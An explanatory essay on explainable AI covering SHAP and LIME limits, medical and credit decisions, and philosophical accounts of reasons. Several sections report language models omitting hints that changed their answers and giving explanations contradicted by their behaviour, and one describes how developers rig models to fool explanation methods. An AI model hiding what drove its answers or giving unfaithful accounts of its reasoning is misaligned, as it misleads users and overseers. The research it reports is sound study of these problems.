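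The first two models have the same SHAP value even though they respond in opposite ways to a rise in income. The first and third can behave identically near this applicant and still have opposite SHAP values, because their scores for other people differ. So she can't tell from the SHAP value whether earning more would help.

The theorem extends this to many inputs. Take any rule for inferring a model's behaviour near a case from such a value. Its sensitivity is its rate of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its rate of ruling it out when it is absent. If both are measured on the models that are hardest for the rule, then

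sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The result requires models flexible enough to bend freely away from the case, as neural networks are. It does not cover linear models.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They tested how well the values showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP came close to random guessing on both. LIME and simple slopes could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

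The theorem shows that people cannot safely use SHAP values to predict what would happen if a feature changed, though it does not make the values false. Several participants in the credit-card interviews used them to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again instead.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit for features that carry much the same information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining a model from a new random starting point can reverse which of the two it relies on more. A ranking of the two features that stays the same after retraining must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it ranks them as tied. The instability appeared in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

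Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This gives a more stable estimate of which features models trained on the data tend to use. But a lender runs one particular model, and if that model relies mainly on income, a reported tie misdescribes it.

### Explanations built to mislead

Developers can also produce misleading explanations on purpose, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial variations of a case, many of which look unlike any real person. A developer can build a model that detects these artificial cases and classifies them by some harmless feature, while classifying real people by race, for example. The explanation then shows the harmless feature as the most important.

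Other researchers have reproduced the attack, and Huang and Hooker describe a similar manipulation of a third method, partial dependence plots, which insurers use to show how predicted risk varies with a feature such as age. To draw one, the software gives every customer the same age, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other ages. Some of the resulting records combine a very young driver with decades of driving experience. A developer can flatten the plot by changing the model's behaviour only on such records, which leaves the predictions for real customers almost unchanged. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports the same kind of manipulation for age and race on COMPAS data covering 5,836 people.

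A company can mislead people more easily with counterfactual explanations, because it can choose which true one to disclose. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have been approved if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for a smaller loan. The lender does not tell her that she would also have been approved if she had been a man.

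Researchers have found partial defences. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combined LIME and SHAP in several ways, and some combinations detected hidden bias substantially better than the original methods. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) introduces a quality score that rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones in every attack tested. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no defence can eliminate such deception in general. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that deception remains possible even when the predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself.

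The attacks require a developer who wants to deceive, so they matter more to a regulator than to a doctor whose hospital built its own tool. Huang and Hooker advise companies to examine the model's outputs for real groups of customers. That check can reveal unequal treatment without any explanation of the model.

### Whether language models report what drove their answers

Researchers often test a language model's reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note that a professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint, since the hint changed the answer.

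Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The measurement is uncertain, though, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

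How much users learn about what influenced a model also depends on whether they see its reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither place. A doctor who sees only the answer would miss most of these influences.

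*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from experiments on three small and medium-sized models, that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. Reasoning that omits one influence can still describe others correctly, so the omission is not conclusive evidence against the rest of it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. A language model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its judgment of a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

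(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, the score is 7/30, or about 23%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests that a model has some access to its own decision criteria.

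In the same experiment, 5–15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men.

Newer models have replaced those in the study, and their developers publish little that would allow a comparison. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a November review, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but their testing and reporting methods differ. Researchers have also trained models to give more faithful reasoning, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that gains on one measure may not carry over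 to another. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence of how faithful its explanations are.

The evidence suggests that language models' explanations contain real information about how the models behave, but some are misleading, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

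Rudin's solution avoids most of these problems, because a readable model needs no second method to explain it. The usual objection is that such a model will be less accurate, but Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure.

Rudin's main example is again COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. A model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. Fewer inputs also mean fewer chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. A judge can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

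She also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results to find and correct faults in the data. The most accurate final models were simple.

These examples date from 2018 or earlier and come from fields in which Rudin worked, so they cannot establish how often a readable model will match a black box's accuracy today. But they do show that a developer shouldn't assume a readable model will be less accurate before trying one.

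Models that work with images and text are harder to make readable. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so the model has to construct useful features of its own. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is much harder to define there, but she believes developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Fleisher reports that many developers see a significant advantage for neural networks in image recognition and translation. A readable model is therefore more promising for a hospital tool that uses a dozen numbers from a form, which is a good candidate, than for one that interprets scans and doctors' notes, which is a much weaker one.

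### What perfect faithfulness would leave open

Faithfulness matters whenever someone has to account for a decision. Fleisher gives the example of a lender who tells an applicant that her income was too low. If the decision rested on something else, the lender has not given her the explanation she was owed, even if the stated reason sounds sensible.

A faithful explanation may not show why a decision was right. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets and found that their SHAP values ranked the features substantially differently in more than a third of comparisons. In one illustration, two models classify a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. Each explanation can be true of its model without showing the defendant which factor, if either,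 makes the classification correct.

Martens and colleagues draw the same distinction for credit, between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also note that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

The two objections to explainable AI therefore call for different remedies. A perfectly faithful explanation would answer the objection that explanations misdescribe the model, but not the objection from Muralidharan and colleagues that Alice needs to know whether palliative care suits her. Bob could give her an exact account of every calculation in the program without answering that question.

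## How a decision was reached and why it is right

The chemotherapy patient who asks why the tool recommended palliative care could want any of three things.

| Her question | The answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work? | It computes 10 + 4A − 6B − 2AB and recommends palliative care below 8 months. | The formula |
| What drove this output? | Mainly the spread of her tumour. Without it, the tool would have predicted 14 months. | The formula, applied to her case |
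| Why is this output correct, if it is? | The formula does not settle this. | Survival data, side effects, and what she wants from the time she has left |

People who ask "why" rarely specify whether they mean how a decision was reached or why it is right. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other. One of the main findings is that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative, which Miller calls the foil. In Miller's invented example, a user asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but people expect an explainer to select only one or two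 causes.

Contrast makes explaining easier. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion paper, the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. If the patient asks why the tool recommended palliative care rather than chemotherapy, her doctor can mention the spread and leave out her kidneys, which never change the advice. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says Miller's point inspired many researchers to work on counterfactual explanations.

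But "Why palliative care rather than chemotherapy?" can be a question about the tool or about the patient's treatment, and the foil, chemotherapy, is the same in both. The spider program has the same problem. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". That explains where the program's rule came from, but a user who doubted the rule would have to check it against actual spiders.

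Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?" Physics explains how planets come to be round, but their roundness has no purpose. Ball bearings are round because their designers made them that way for a purpose. The 4 months that the chemotherapy tool adds for good kidney function are like the roundness of planets, because nobody chose the number for a reason.

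### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that even a simple model may not answer all three questions, because people confuse two problems, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for anyone to grasp. It is nonintuitive if people can read a rule but cannot give a sensible explanation of why it should hold.

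Selbst and Barocas borrow their examples from the legal scholar Paul Ohm. In one, a marketer chooses which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they most often eat for breakfast. In another, the police pick out the group in a park most likely to cause trouble based on how its members do their hair or how far apart they walk. Each rule can be stated in one sentence, yet nobody can say why it works. Selbst and Barocas avoid the word "counterintuitive" because people have no expectations for such rules to contradict.

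People normally rely on intuition to judge a model from its description. A loan officer who reads that late payments lower a score approves of the rule at once because everyone has a ready story about borrowers who pay late, but that story comes from the officer rather than the model. Intuition can catch obviously good and obviously bad rules, but it fails on true patterns that nobody had thought of, and Selbst and Barocas see finding such patterns as the greatest value of machine learning. Restricting models to causes would not help, since the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation.

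An explanation that comes easily to mind can also be wrong. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* discusses a system that detects a link between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. Someone who reads this rule might conclude that asthmatics resist infection better and need less care. More likely, hospitals treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively, and the treatment improves their odds. A doctor can't judge the rule without knowing about that practice, which isn't in the model. When nobody knows of such a third factor, even a rich explanation of the system may leave reviewers unable to tell whether its recommendation is justified. Zerilli still thinks it would be rash to discard the finding.

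### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration that led an agent to decide as they did. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it influenced the agent.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining and justifying a decision with a student, John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. A blood donation van is visiting his university, and he knows that the transfusion service tests donated blood and tells donors the results. He can't be bothered to ask his doctor for a test, so he gives blood instead. His wish to find out whether he is infected explains why he donated, and donating was an effective way to find out. But it doesn't justify donating, because he put potential recipients at risk when a safer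 test was available. A healthy student who gave blood to help accident victims would have a reason that does count in favour of donating.

Babic and colleagues then turn the distinction against LIME, SHAP and similar methods. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person who receives a post hoc explanation expects the system's motivating reason, meaning whatever actually led to the output.
2. The explanation comes from a second model fitted to the first one's outputs, so it does not report what led to the output.
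3. The fitting procedure looks for features that reproduce the output. It does not reliably track whether those features support the decision morally, so the explanation is not a reliable source of normative reasons either.
4. To judge the decision, the person needs normative reasons.

The person therefore gets neither what they were promised nor what they need. *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023), by two of the same authors, had already made the complaint about broken promises and called explainable AI "fool's gold".

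The claim that explanations do not show what led to the output is the older objection about faithfulness. As before, it does not apply to counterfactual explanations or readable models. Better methods could weaken this part of the argument further.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* supports the separate claim about normative reasons, observing that explanation methods describe how a model arrived at a prediction and do not offer good reasons for a decision. But "not reliably" allows that explanations may give good reasons some of the time. Experts who label training cases correctly do so by attending to things that matter, and a model that learns to match their labels will often depend on those things too. Late payments, for example, affect credit scores and are also a good reason for a lender to be careful. Many explanations of an accurate model will therefore name good reasons,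 but they don't show which of the named features are good reasons and which are accidents of the data.

### The appeal judge and the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues rely mainly on cases to support the claim that normative reasons are what people need. In many appeals in American federal courts, the judges accept the trial court's findings of fact and ask only whether the trial judge made legal errors. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but she still reviews the quality of the reasons in the written opinion, not the psychology behind it. Several legal routes can lead to the same result, and judges may not know what moved them. If courts can work this way, Babic and colleagues see no need to demand an account of a machine's inner workings.

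The comparison is weak in one respect, because the trial judge who decided the case also wrote the opinion giving the grounds. When a black box ranks patients, a person who did not produce the ranking has to supply the grounds, usually afterwards. Babic and colleagues accept this and want people, not software, to write justifications. But then a reviewer has to check that the ranking fits the stated grounds. An appeal judge can make the equivalent check by reading the opinion against the record.

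Another example from Babic and colleagues supports less than they claim. A child throws a rock at a window, and the parent asks for an explanation. The parent wants to know why the child thought throwing the rock was acceptable, not how the child bent down and picked it up. Babic and colleagues take this as a request for normative reasons, but the parent is asking what the child took to be in favour of throwing the rock, which is a motivating reason by their own definition. The example shows that people want reasons rather than mechanics, but not that they are indifferent to which reasons actually led to the action.

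Tom's case is closer to the systems in dispute. He needs a kidney, there are too few for everyone, and an automated system has placed him low in the queue. A SHAP chart could list the facts that lowered his position, but he could still ask whether those facts should lower anyone's priority. For Babic and colleagues, an adequate answer compares Tom with the other patients on how badly they need the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether they could cope with major surgery, and how many quality-adjusted life-years they would gain. It may also include limits that hold regardless of the consequences, such as a rule that a patient's race or religion must never count.

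They then make the case extreme. Of the 100 patients in the queue, the first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom is Black and in position 57. Nobody has to open the black box to see that this order is hard to defend, and to that extent the case supports the argument.

In two respects, though, the justification depends on how the system reached the order. First, the rule that race must never count applies to what determines the ranking, so if two systems produced the same queue and only one used race, only that one would break the rule. Second, Babic and colleagues allow that someone might defend even this queue if a coin toss had produced it, because the procedure was neutral. The same list would then be defensible or not depending on how it was produced. The list is itself evidence of how it was produced,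 since a fair draw would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Babic and colleagues take no general position on whether a justification should be based on the process, the outcome or both, and expect the answer to vary with the context.

So some of the normative reasons that bear on Tom's place are facts about what determined it. This gives LIME and SHAP less support than it may seem to, because an auditor can test whether the system uses race by changing the recorded race, running the system again and comparing the results. A further test is needed for proxies, which are variables such as postcode that the model uses in place of race. Neither test requires a full account of how the model works.

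### Whether a model has reasons at all

The charge that explanations miss a model's motivating reasons assumes that the model has such reasons. Babic and colleagues themselves doubt this, writing that machines do not in general have "readily discernible motivations". If they are right, LIME may fail to report a motivating reason because there is none, and a more faithful method would fail too.

Zerilli uses another of Dennett's ideas, the intentional stance, to defend the view that explainable AI can give reasons. Taking this stance means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because that makes its behaviour easier to predict. For example, people predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, not by tracing the current through its chips. Zerilli attributes beliefs to a model only in this sense, and makes no claim about what is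 going on inside it.

He applies the idea to a network that assigns risk scores to prisoners up for parole. Its beliefs are the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations it has learned. Suppose it rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, or if they have many past offences, and rates well-behaved prisoners as low-risk. An observer who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score. If the generalisations turned out to rely on the prisoner's Hispanic heritage, a lawyer could use that to challenge the score.

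On this account an explanation must be brief, and it must predict the system's behaviour at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. Zerilli gives the example of a city council that bans tall buildings. Brain scans of every member during the debate would be more detailed than the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, but far less useful. Such an explanation gives someone who already knows the field what they need to assess a decision, though he doesn't think it makes the decision right. A reader who learns that a classifier took snow as a sign of a wolf can reject that reason, because snow is not a property of wolves.

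The snow example shows that an explanation can expose a classifier's bad reason for an answer without showing whether the answer is correct. The animal may still be a wolf even though the classifier relied on the snow. If the classifier had relied on the shape of the ears instead, its answer could still have been wrong.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view by asking who is to blame. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, puts April among the top three applicants for a post. She has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language, which give him good but not conclusive grounds. The company's software leaves her out of its top three. April is a Black woman, and the software may be biased against Black women. Or it may have ranked her lower because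 people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary either way. If he follows a biased recommendation that he had good grounds to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination.

Herbert needs to compare the software's reasons with his own. For this purpose, Baum and colleagues count any information that plays the right role in determining the output as a motivating reason, whether or not the system is aware of it. Herbert's assessment might differ from the software's on a fact, such as how much experience April has, or on how a fact should count. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree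 and also as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, sees evidence of a rich and well-connected family. He would learn from a counterfactual explanation that April would have been recommended without the bribe, but not whether the bribe counted against her, cancelled the value of her degree, or both.

No current method reports roles and weights in this way. Baum and colleagues admit that a network may contain no process of weighing reasons, or none that people could follow. They hope developers can build a simpler system that behaves like the original in similar cases and to which people can properly attribute reasons. Their proposal is therefore more a research programme than a defence of existing tools.

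Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues that neither of the two main philosophical accounts of reasons fits these systems. On one account, reasons are causes or dispositions inside the agent. An agent with a motivating reason must take something to count in favour of the decision, and it is unclear how the internal states of a black box could amount to that attitude. On the other account, explaining someone's reasons means interpreting them so that the decision appears in a positive light from their own point of view. The interpreter must accurately say why the consideration mattered to them. An interpreter of the wolf classifier would have to say why it regards snow as a good reason to answer "wolf", but could say only that snow and wolves appeared together in the training pictures.

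Graff would call the outputs of these methods causal explanations instead. Much of Herbert's case would stay the same under that name. He could still learn that the ranking depended on applicants' postcodes, treat this as a causal fact, and ask whether postcode was standing in for race. But he would lose the impression that the software had weighed the matter, which is one motive for deferring to it. Graff's practical worry is that talk of reasons creates false expectations and possibly over-reliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong.

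Language models make the dispute harder to settle because they readily answer questions about why a consideration matters. On Graff's second account, the answer must also be accurate. The model that refused to swerve into four women, on the grounds that it would avoid active measures, then swerved into four men, so its answer was inaccurate.

### Stating a reason and being bound by it

Zerilli's standard for explanations depends partly on a comparison with people, who often don't know why they decided as they did. In one experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Some philosophers infer that human decisions are as opaque as those of neural networks, and that it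 would be unfair to expect more from a machine than a plausible account after the fact.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that this overlooks what people do after giving reasons. When the participants later saw the same pairs of faces, they kept choosing the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally picked. In a related study, participants rated a political statement, and the researchers misled some of them about which position they had taken. Many defended the position they had not taken, and the change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons. Peters concludes that stating a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who says that she turned down an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with even less, so she tends to make later decisions that fit the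 reason she gave.

Explaining a model's decision does not make the model start deciding for the stated reason. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation software cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a parole officer who cited age would be somewhat inclined to start deciding by age. Developers could force the model to follow its explanations, but Peters thinks this would usually sacrifice the accuracy that made them choose a black box.

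Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and notes that he knows of no study that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. In the studies of faces and political statements, the participants' reasons became true of their later choices but remained false of the first one. If a lender gives an applicant a false reason for refusing her and then follows it in later decisions, later applicants benefit, but she still doesn't know why she was refused. A person can also follow a bad reason as consistently as a good one.

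The contrast is again somewhat less clear for language models, because a reason that a model has written can influence its later answers in the same conversation. But a new conversation with the next applicant starts without that reason, unless someone has stored the text or trained the model on it.

In a later reply about AI in science, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters argues that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs, so he does not oppose it as such. He also points out that all inductive research carries some risk of error.

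### When the cause of a decision bears on its correctness

Babic and colleagues concede one exception to their account of appeals. The appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge took a bribe. They treat this as an extreme case, but it matters for the whole argument because the bribe helps explain why the judge ruled that way but doesn't change the written reasons.

The bribe matters partly because it is evidence about whether the ruling is right. The ruling could still be correct in law, but a reader can no longer rely on the judge having honestly tried to get it right. What drives a model's output can be evidence in the same way. Suppose a hospital tool relies on the lesion in 80% of scans and is right in 95% of those. In the other 20%, it relies on traces of the X-ray machine and is right only 55% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the fault is like the one in the Mount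 Sinai model.

| What the doctor learns about this scan | Chance that the output is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| A perfectly reliable explanation points to the lesion | 95% |
| A perfectly reliable explanation points to the machine | 55% |
| An explanation that identifies the cause correctly in 80% of scans points to the machine | 75% |

Here, knowing how the tool reached its output clearly helps the doctor decide whether to accept it. How much it helps depends on how faithful the explanation is. In half of the scans that the less reliable explanation flags, the tool relied on the lesion after all. The doctor also needs knowledge that no explanation contains. She needs to know how often the tool is right in each kind of case, or at least enough medicine to see that traces of a machine are a bad sign. Nobody has that background knowledge for a rule like the one about breakfast fruit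 and shoes, so learning what drove the output does not help the doctor decide.

The bribe also matters apart from its value as evidence, because both sides in a trial are entitled to a judge who has not been bribed, even if an honest judge would have ruled the same way. April has a similar claim. If Herbert rejects her because she is a Black woman, he discriminates against her, even if another applicant was better qualified and an impartial manager would have rejected her too. In such cases the motivating reason is part of what makes the decision wrong, so giving good grounds for the decision afterwards does not make it right.

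How much the two kinds of reason differ therefore depends on the decision. When people compete for a job, a loan or a kidney, each has a claim not to lose out for certain reasons, and someone has to find out whether those reasons affected the decision. But when a program recommends treatment for one patient, palliative care, if it suits her, does so however the program arrived at it. What drove the output matters to her mainly as evidence of whether the recommendation is right.

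## The argument that patients need reasons tied to their own values

A patient choosing between chemotherapy and palliative care has to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, and she can't learn how to do that from an explanation of how a program works. Muralidharan and colleagues start from shared decision-making, the medical norm that doctor and patient choose a treatment together in light of the patient's values. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* describes what this requires in practice. The clinician helps the patient understand her illness, asks what matters most to her and why, and sets out the options with their risks and benefits. They then discuss how each option fits what she has said.

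Put as premises, and close to the paper's own wording, the argument runs:

1. Treatment decisions ought to be justifiable to the patient.
2. A decision is justifiable to a patient only if it is compatible with her values and preferences and she is able to see that it is.
3. Algorithmic transparency reveals how a model's output depended on its inputs, which are often proxies for what matters. It does not reveal whether the recommendation fits the patient's values.
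4. Therefore, making a model transparent does not make its recommendations justifiable to the patient.

"Justifiable" can mean several things here. A belief can be justified because good evidence supports it, and a decision can be justified because it meets the standards that apply to it. Muralidharan and colleagues add interpersonal justification, which means giving another person reasons in a form she can follow. This doesn't have to involve new facts. A patient may already know that chemotherapy causes nausea and that she hates nausea, and still need help seeing what this means for her choice. If no treatment fits her values well, the justifiable one is whichever fits best.

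### Why the same forecast can support different treatments

The paper defends the demand for fit with two invented patients, Hal and Sal, both with cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them six more months, with a great deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and is not waiting for anything. Sal's daughter will give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. Chemotherapy would plausibly make Sal's life go better and Hal's go worse, even though their medical facts are the same.

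The chemotherapy tool from the earlier sections can show how this affects a recommendation. It recommends palliative care to a patient with a predicted gain of 6 months, because its threshold is 8. Suppose such a patient would live 10 months without chemotherapy and therefore 16 with it. On the scale used for QALYs, where 1 is full health, she rates a month without treatment at 0.8. Her rating for a month on chemotherapy depends on how much the side effects would bother her. Two patients with identical kidneys and tumours can then get these results, in quality-adjusted months:

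| Patient | Palliative care | Chemotherapy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates a month on chemotherapy at 0.7 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 16 × 0.7 = 11.2 | Chemotherapy |
| Rates a month on chemotherapy at 0.4 | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 16 × 0.4 = 6.4 | Palliative care |

The two options are equally good for a patient who rates those months at 0.5, since 16 × 0.5 = 8. The tool doesn't use the ratings, so it gives both patients the same advice and the same explanation, and the advice is wrong for the first patient.

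The 8-month threshold depends on an unstated judgement about how bad the side effects are. If g is the number of months gained and q is the patient's rating of a month on chemotherapy, treatment is better when (10 + g) × q is more than 8. With g = 8, the break-even rating is 8/18, or about 0.44, so the threshold suits only patients who would rate their months on chemotherapy at about that level. The first patient should accept chemotherapy for any gain above 1.4 months, and the second only for a gain above 10 months.

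IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments, which trade length of life against comfort in different ways, so its rankings also depended on how the two were weighed. A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of Watson. Watson's agreement with hospital cancer teams ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%, and was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease. Values probably matter more in those cases, but the review also links low agreement to hospitals' limited access to the recommended treatments, so the figures don't show that values were the cause.

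In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall proposed a remedy she called value-flexible AI. As Muralidharan and colleagues describe it, such a system collects the patient's preferences over the possible outcomes of treatment and then generates the decision that best fits them. Given the ratings 0.7 and 0.4, the chemotherapy tool would rightly advise the two patients differently.

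Muralidharan and colleagues consider this important but insufficient, partly because milestones are hard to program. Suppose the second patient's grandchild is due in month 14. She will probably live to see the birth if she has chemotherapy, and will probably die before it if she doesn't. The sum still gives 6.4 against 8.0, yet she could reasonably choose chemotherapy because she wants to be alive for the birth. A questionnaire long enough to cover every such wish would be too burdensome to fill in, and a short standard one would miss wishes particular to her. Her answers may also go out of date, for instance if her daughter learns of the pregnancy only after the patient has completed the questionnaire.

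### Why the patient has to see the fit

Even a value-flexible system with a perfect questionnaire would meet only half of the second premise, because the patient might still not understand why the recommendation suits her. To show that this matters, Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who tells a patient that he has known her for thirty years, that this option is best for her, and that she should trust him. He is right, and she has good evidence that he is. They still find the exchange authoritarian, because he has taken over a decision about her body and given her nothing to deliberate with.

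The example doesn't show that doctors must give every patient these reasons. Some people would be happy with such a doctor, and Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, cite research showing that cancer patients vary in how much they want to take part in decisions. But it seems wrong to withhold the reasons from a patient who wants them. Bjerring and Busch's claim that patients are "morally entitled to understand" allows for these differences, since a person can decline what she is entitled to. There is also a practical reason to explain, apart from autonomy. Patients who share in a decision are more likely to follow the treatment, and understanding why it is right for them plausibly contributes to that.

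Alice's case shows how a recommendation without reasons can leave a doctor and patient unable to decide whether to follow it. Bob knows that the program's target is QALYs, but not whether it recommended palliative care because patients like Alice suffer badly on chemotherapy or because chemotherapy would not keep them alive for six months. If the side effects were severe, Alice might prefer palliative care after all, and if she would die before the birth anyway, she would lose her main reason for choosing chemotherapy. But Bob could also be right that chemotherapy suits her best. If he ignores the program whenever he disagrees, it is useless to him, but if he follows it anyway, he imposes a choice that neither of them can assess, which Muralidharan and colleagues regard as a form of paternalism.

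### What a list of influences tells the patient

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that explaining the program's recommendation may not solve the problem. They imagine that Hal receives a LIME explanation and learns that the program recommended palliative care largely because he plays badminton. In the training data, experts happened to judge palliative care best for the patients who played badminton. Hal can't tell whether badminton is a good proxy for something medically important or whether the researchers overvalued the ability to play sport. Palliative care would suit him whether or not he played badminton, so the explanation may lead him to reject good advice because its basis looks silly.

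Two of the three authors have since described a more realistic patient. Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy could give him a few more years, with some chance of remission, but would probably take away his appetite and cause nausea and mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy meals with his community. Palliative care therefore fits his values better, though he doesn't see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The program recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group.

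In this story, ethnicity is correlated with Dave's preferences and with his susceptibility to side effects. These are correct-making features, facts that make a decision the right one. Susan checks her reasoning again and finds no mistake, because most patients would accept those side effects for the extra years. She typed Dave's background into his notes herself but has overlooked what it might mean for this choice. Telling her that the treatment could ruin Dave's enjoyment of food, when shared meals matter so much to him, would correct the oversight, but telling her that the program used his ethnicity would not, and might make her suspect discrimination.

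Both cases support the third premise where the inputs are proxies, but they support it less well where a model calculates something that people care about. The formula in the chemotherapy tool produces a number of months, so a doctor who can read it can tell the two patients that each would gain 6 months and that the hospital set the threshold at 8. The first patient needs only 1.4 extra months to make treatment worthwhile, so she now has a good reason to reject the advice. Transparency alone did not establish whether the advice fits her values, but it gave her a fact she needed to work that out. Muralidharan and colleagues write that even information about how a model reached a particular decision does not help to justify it "except by sheer coincidence", which is too strong for a tool of this kind.

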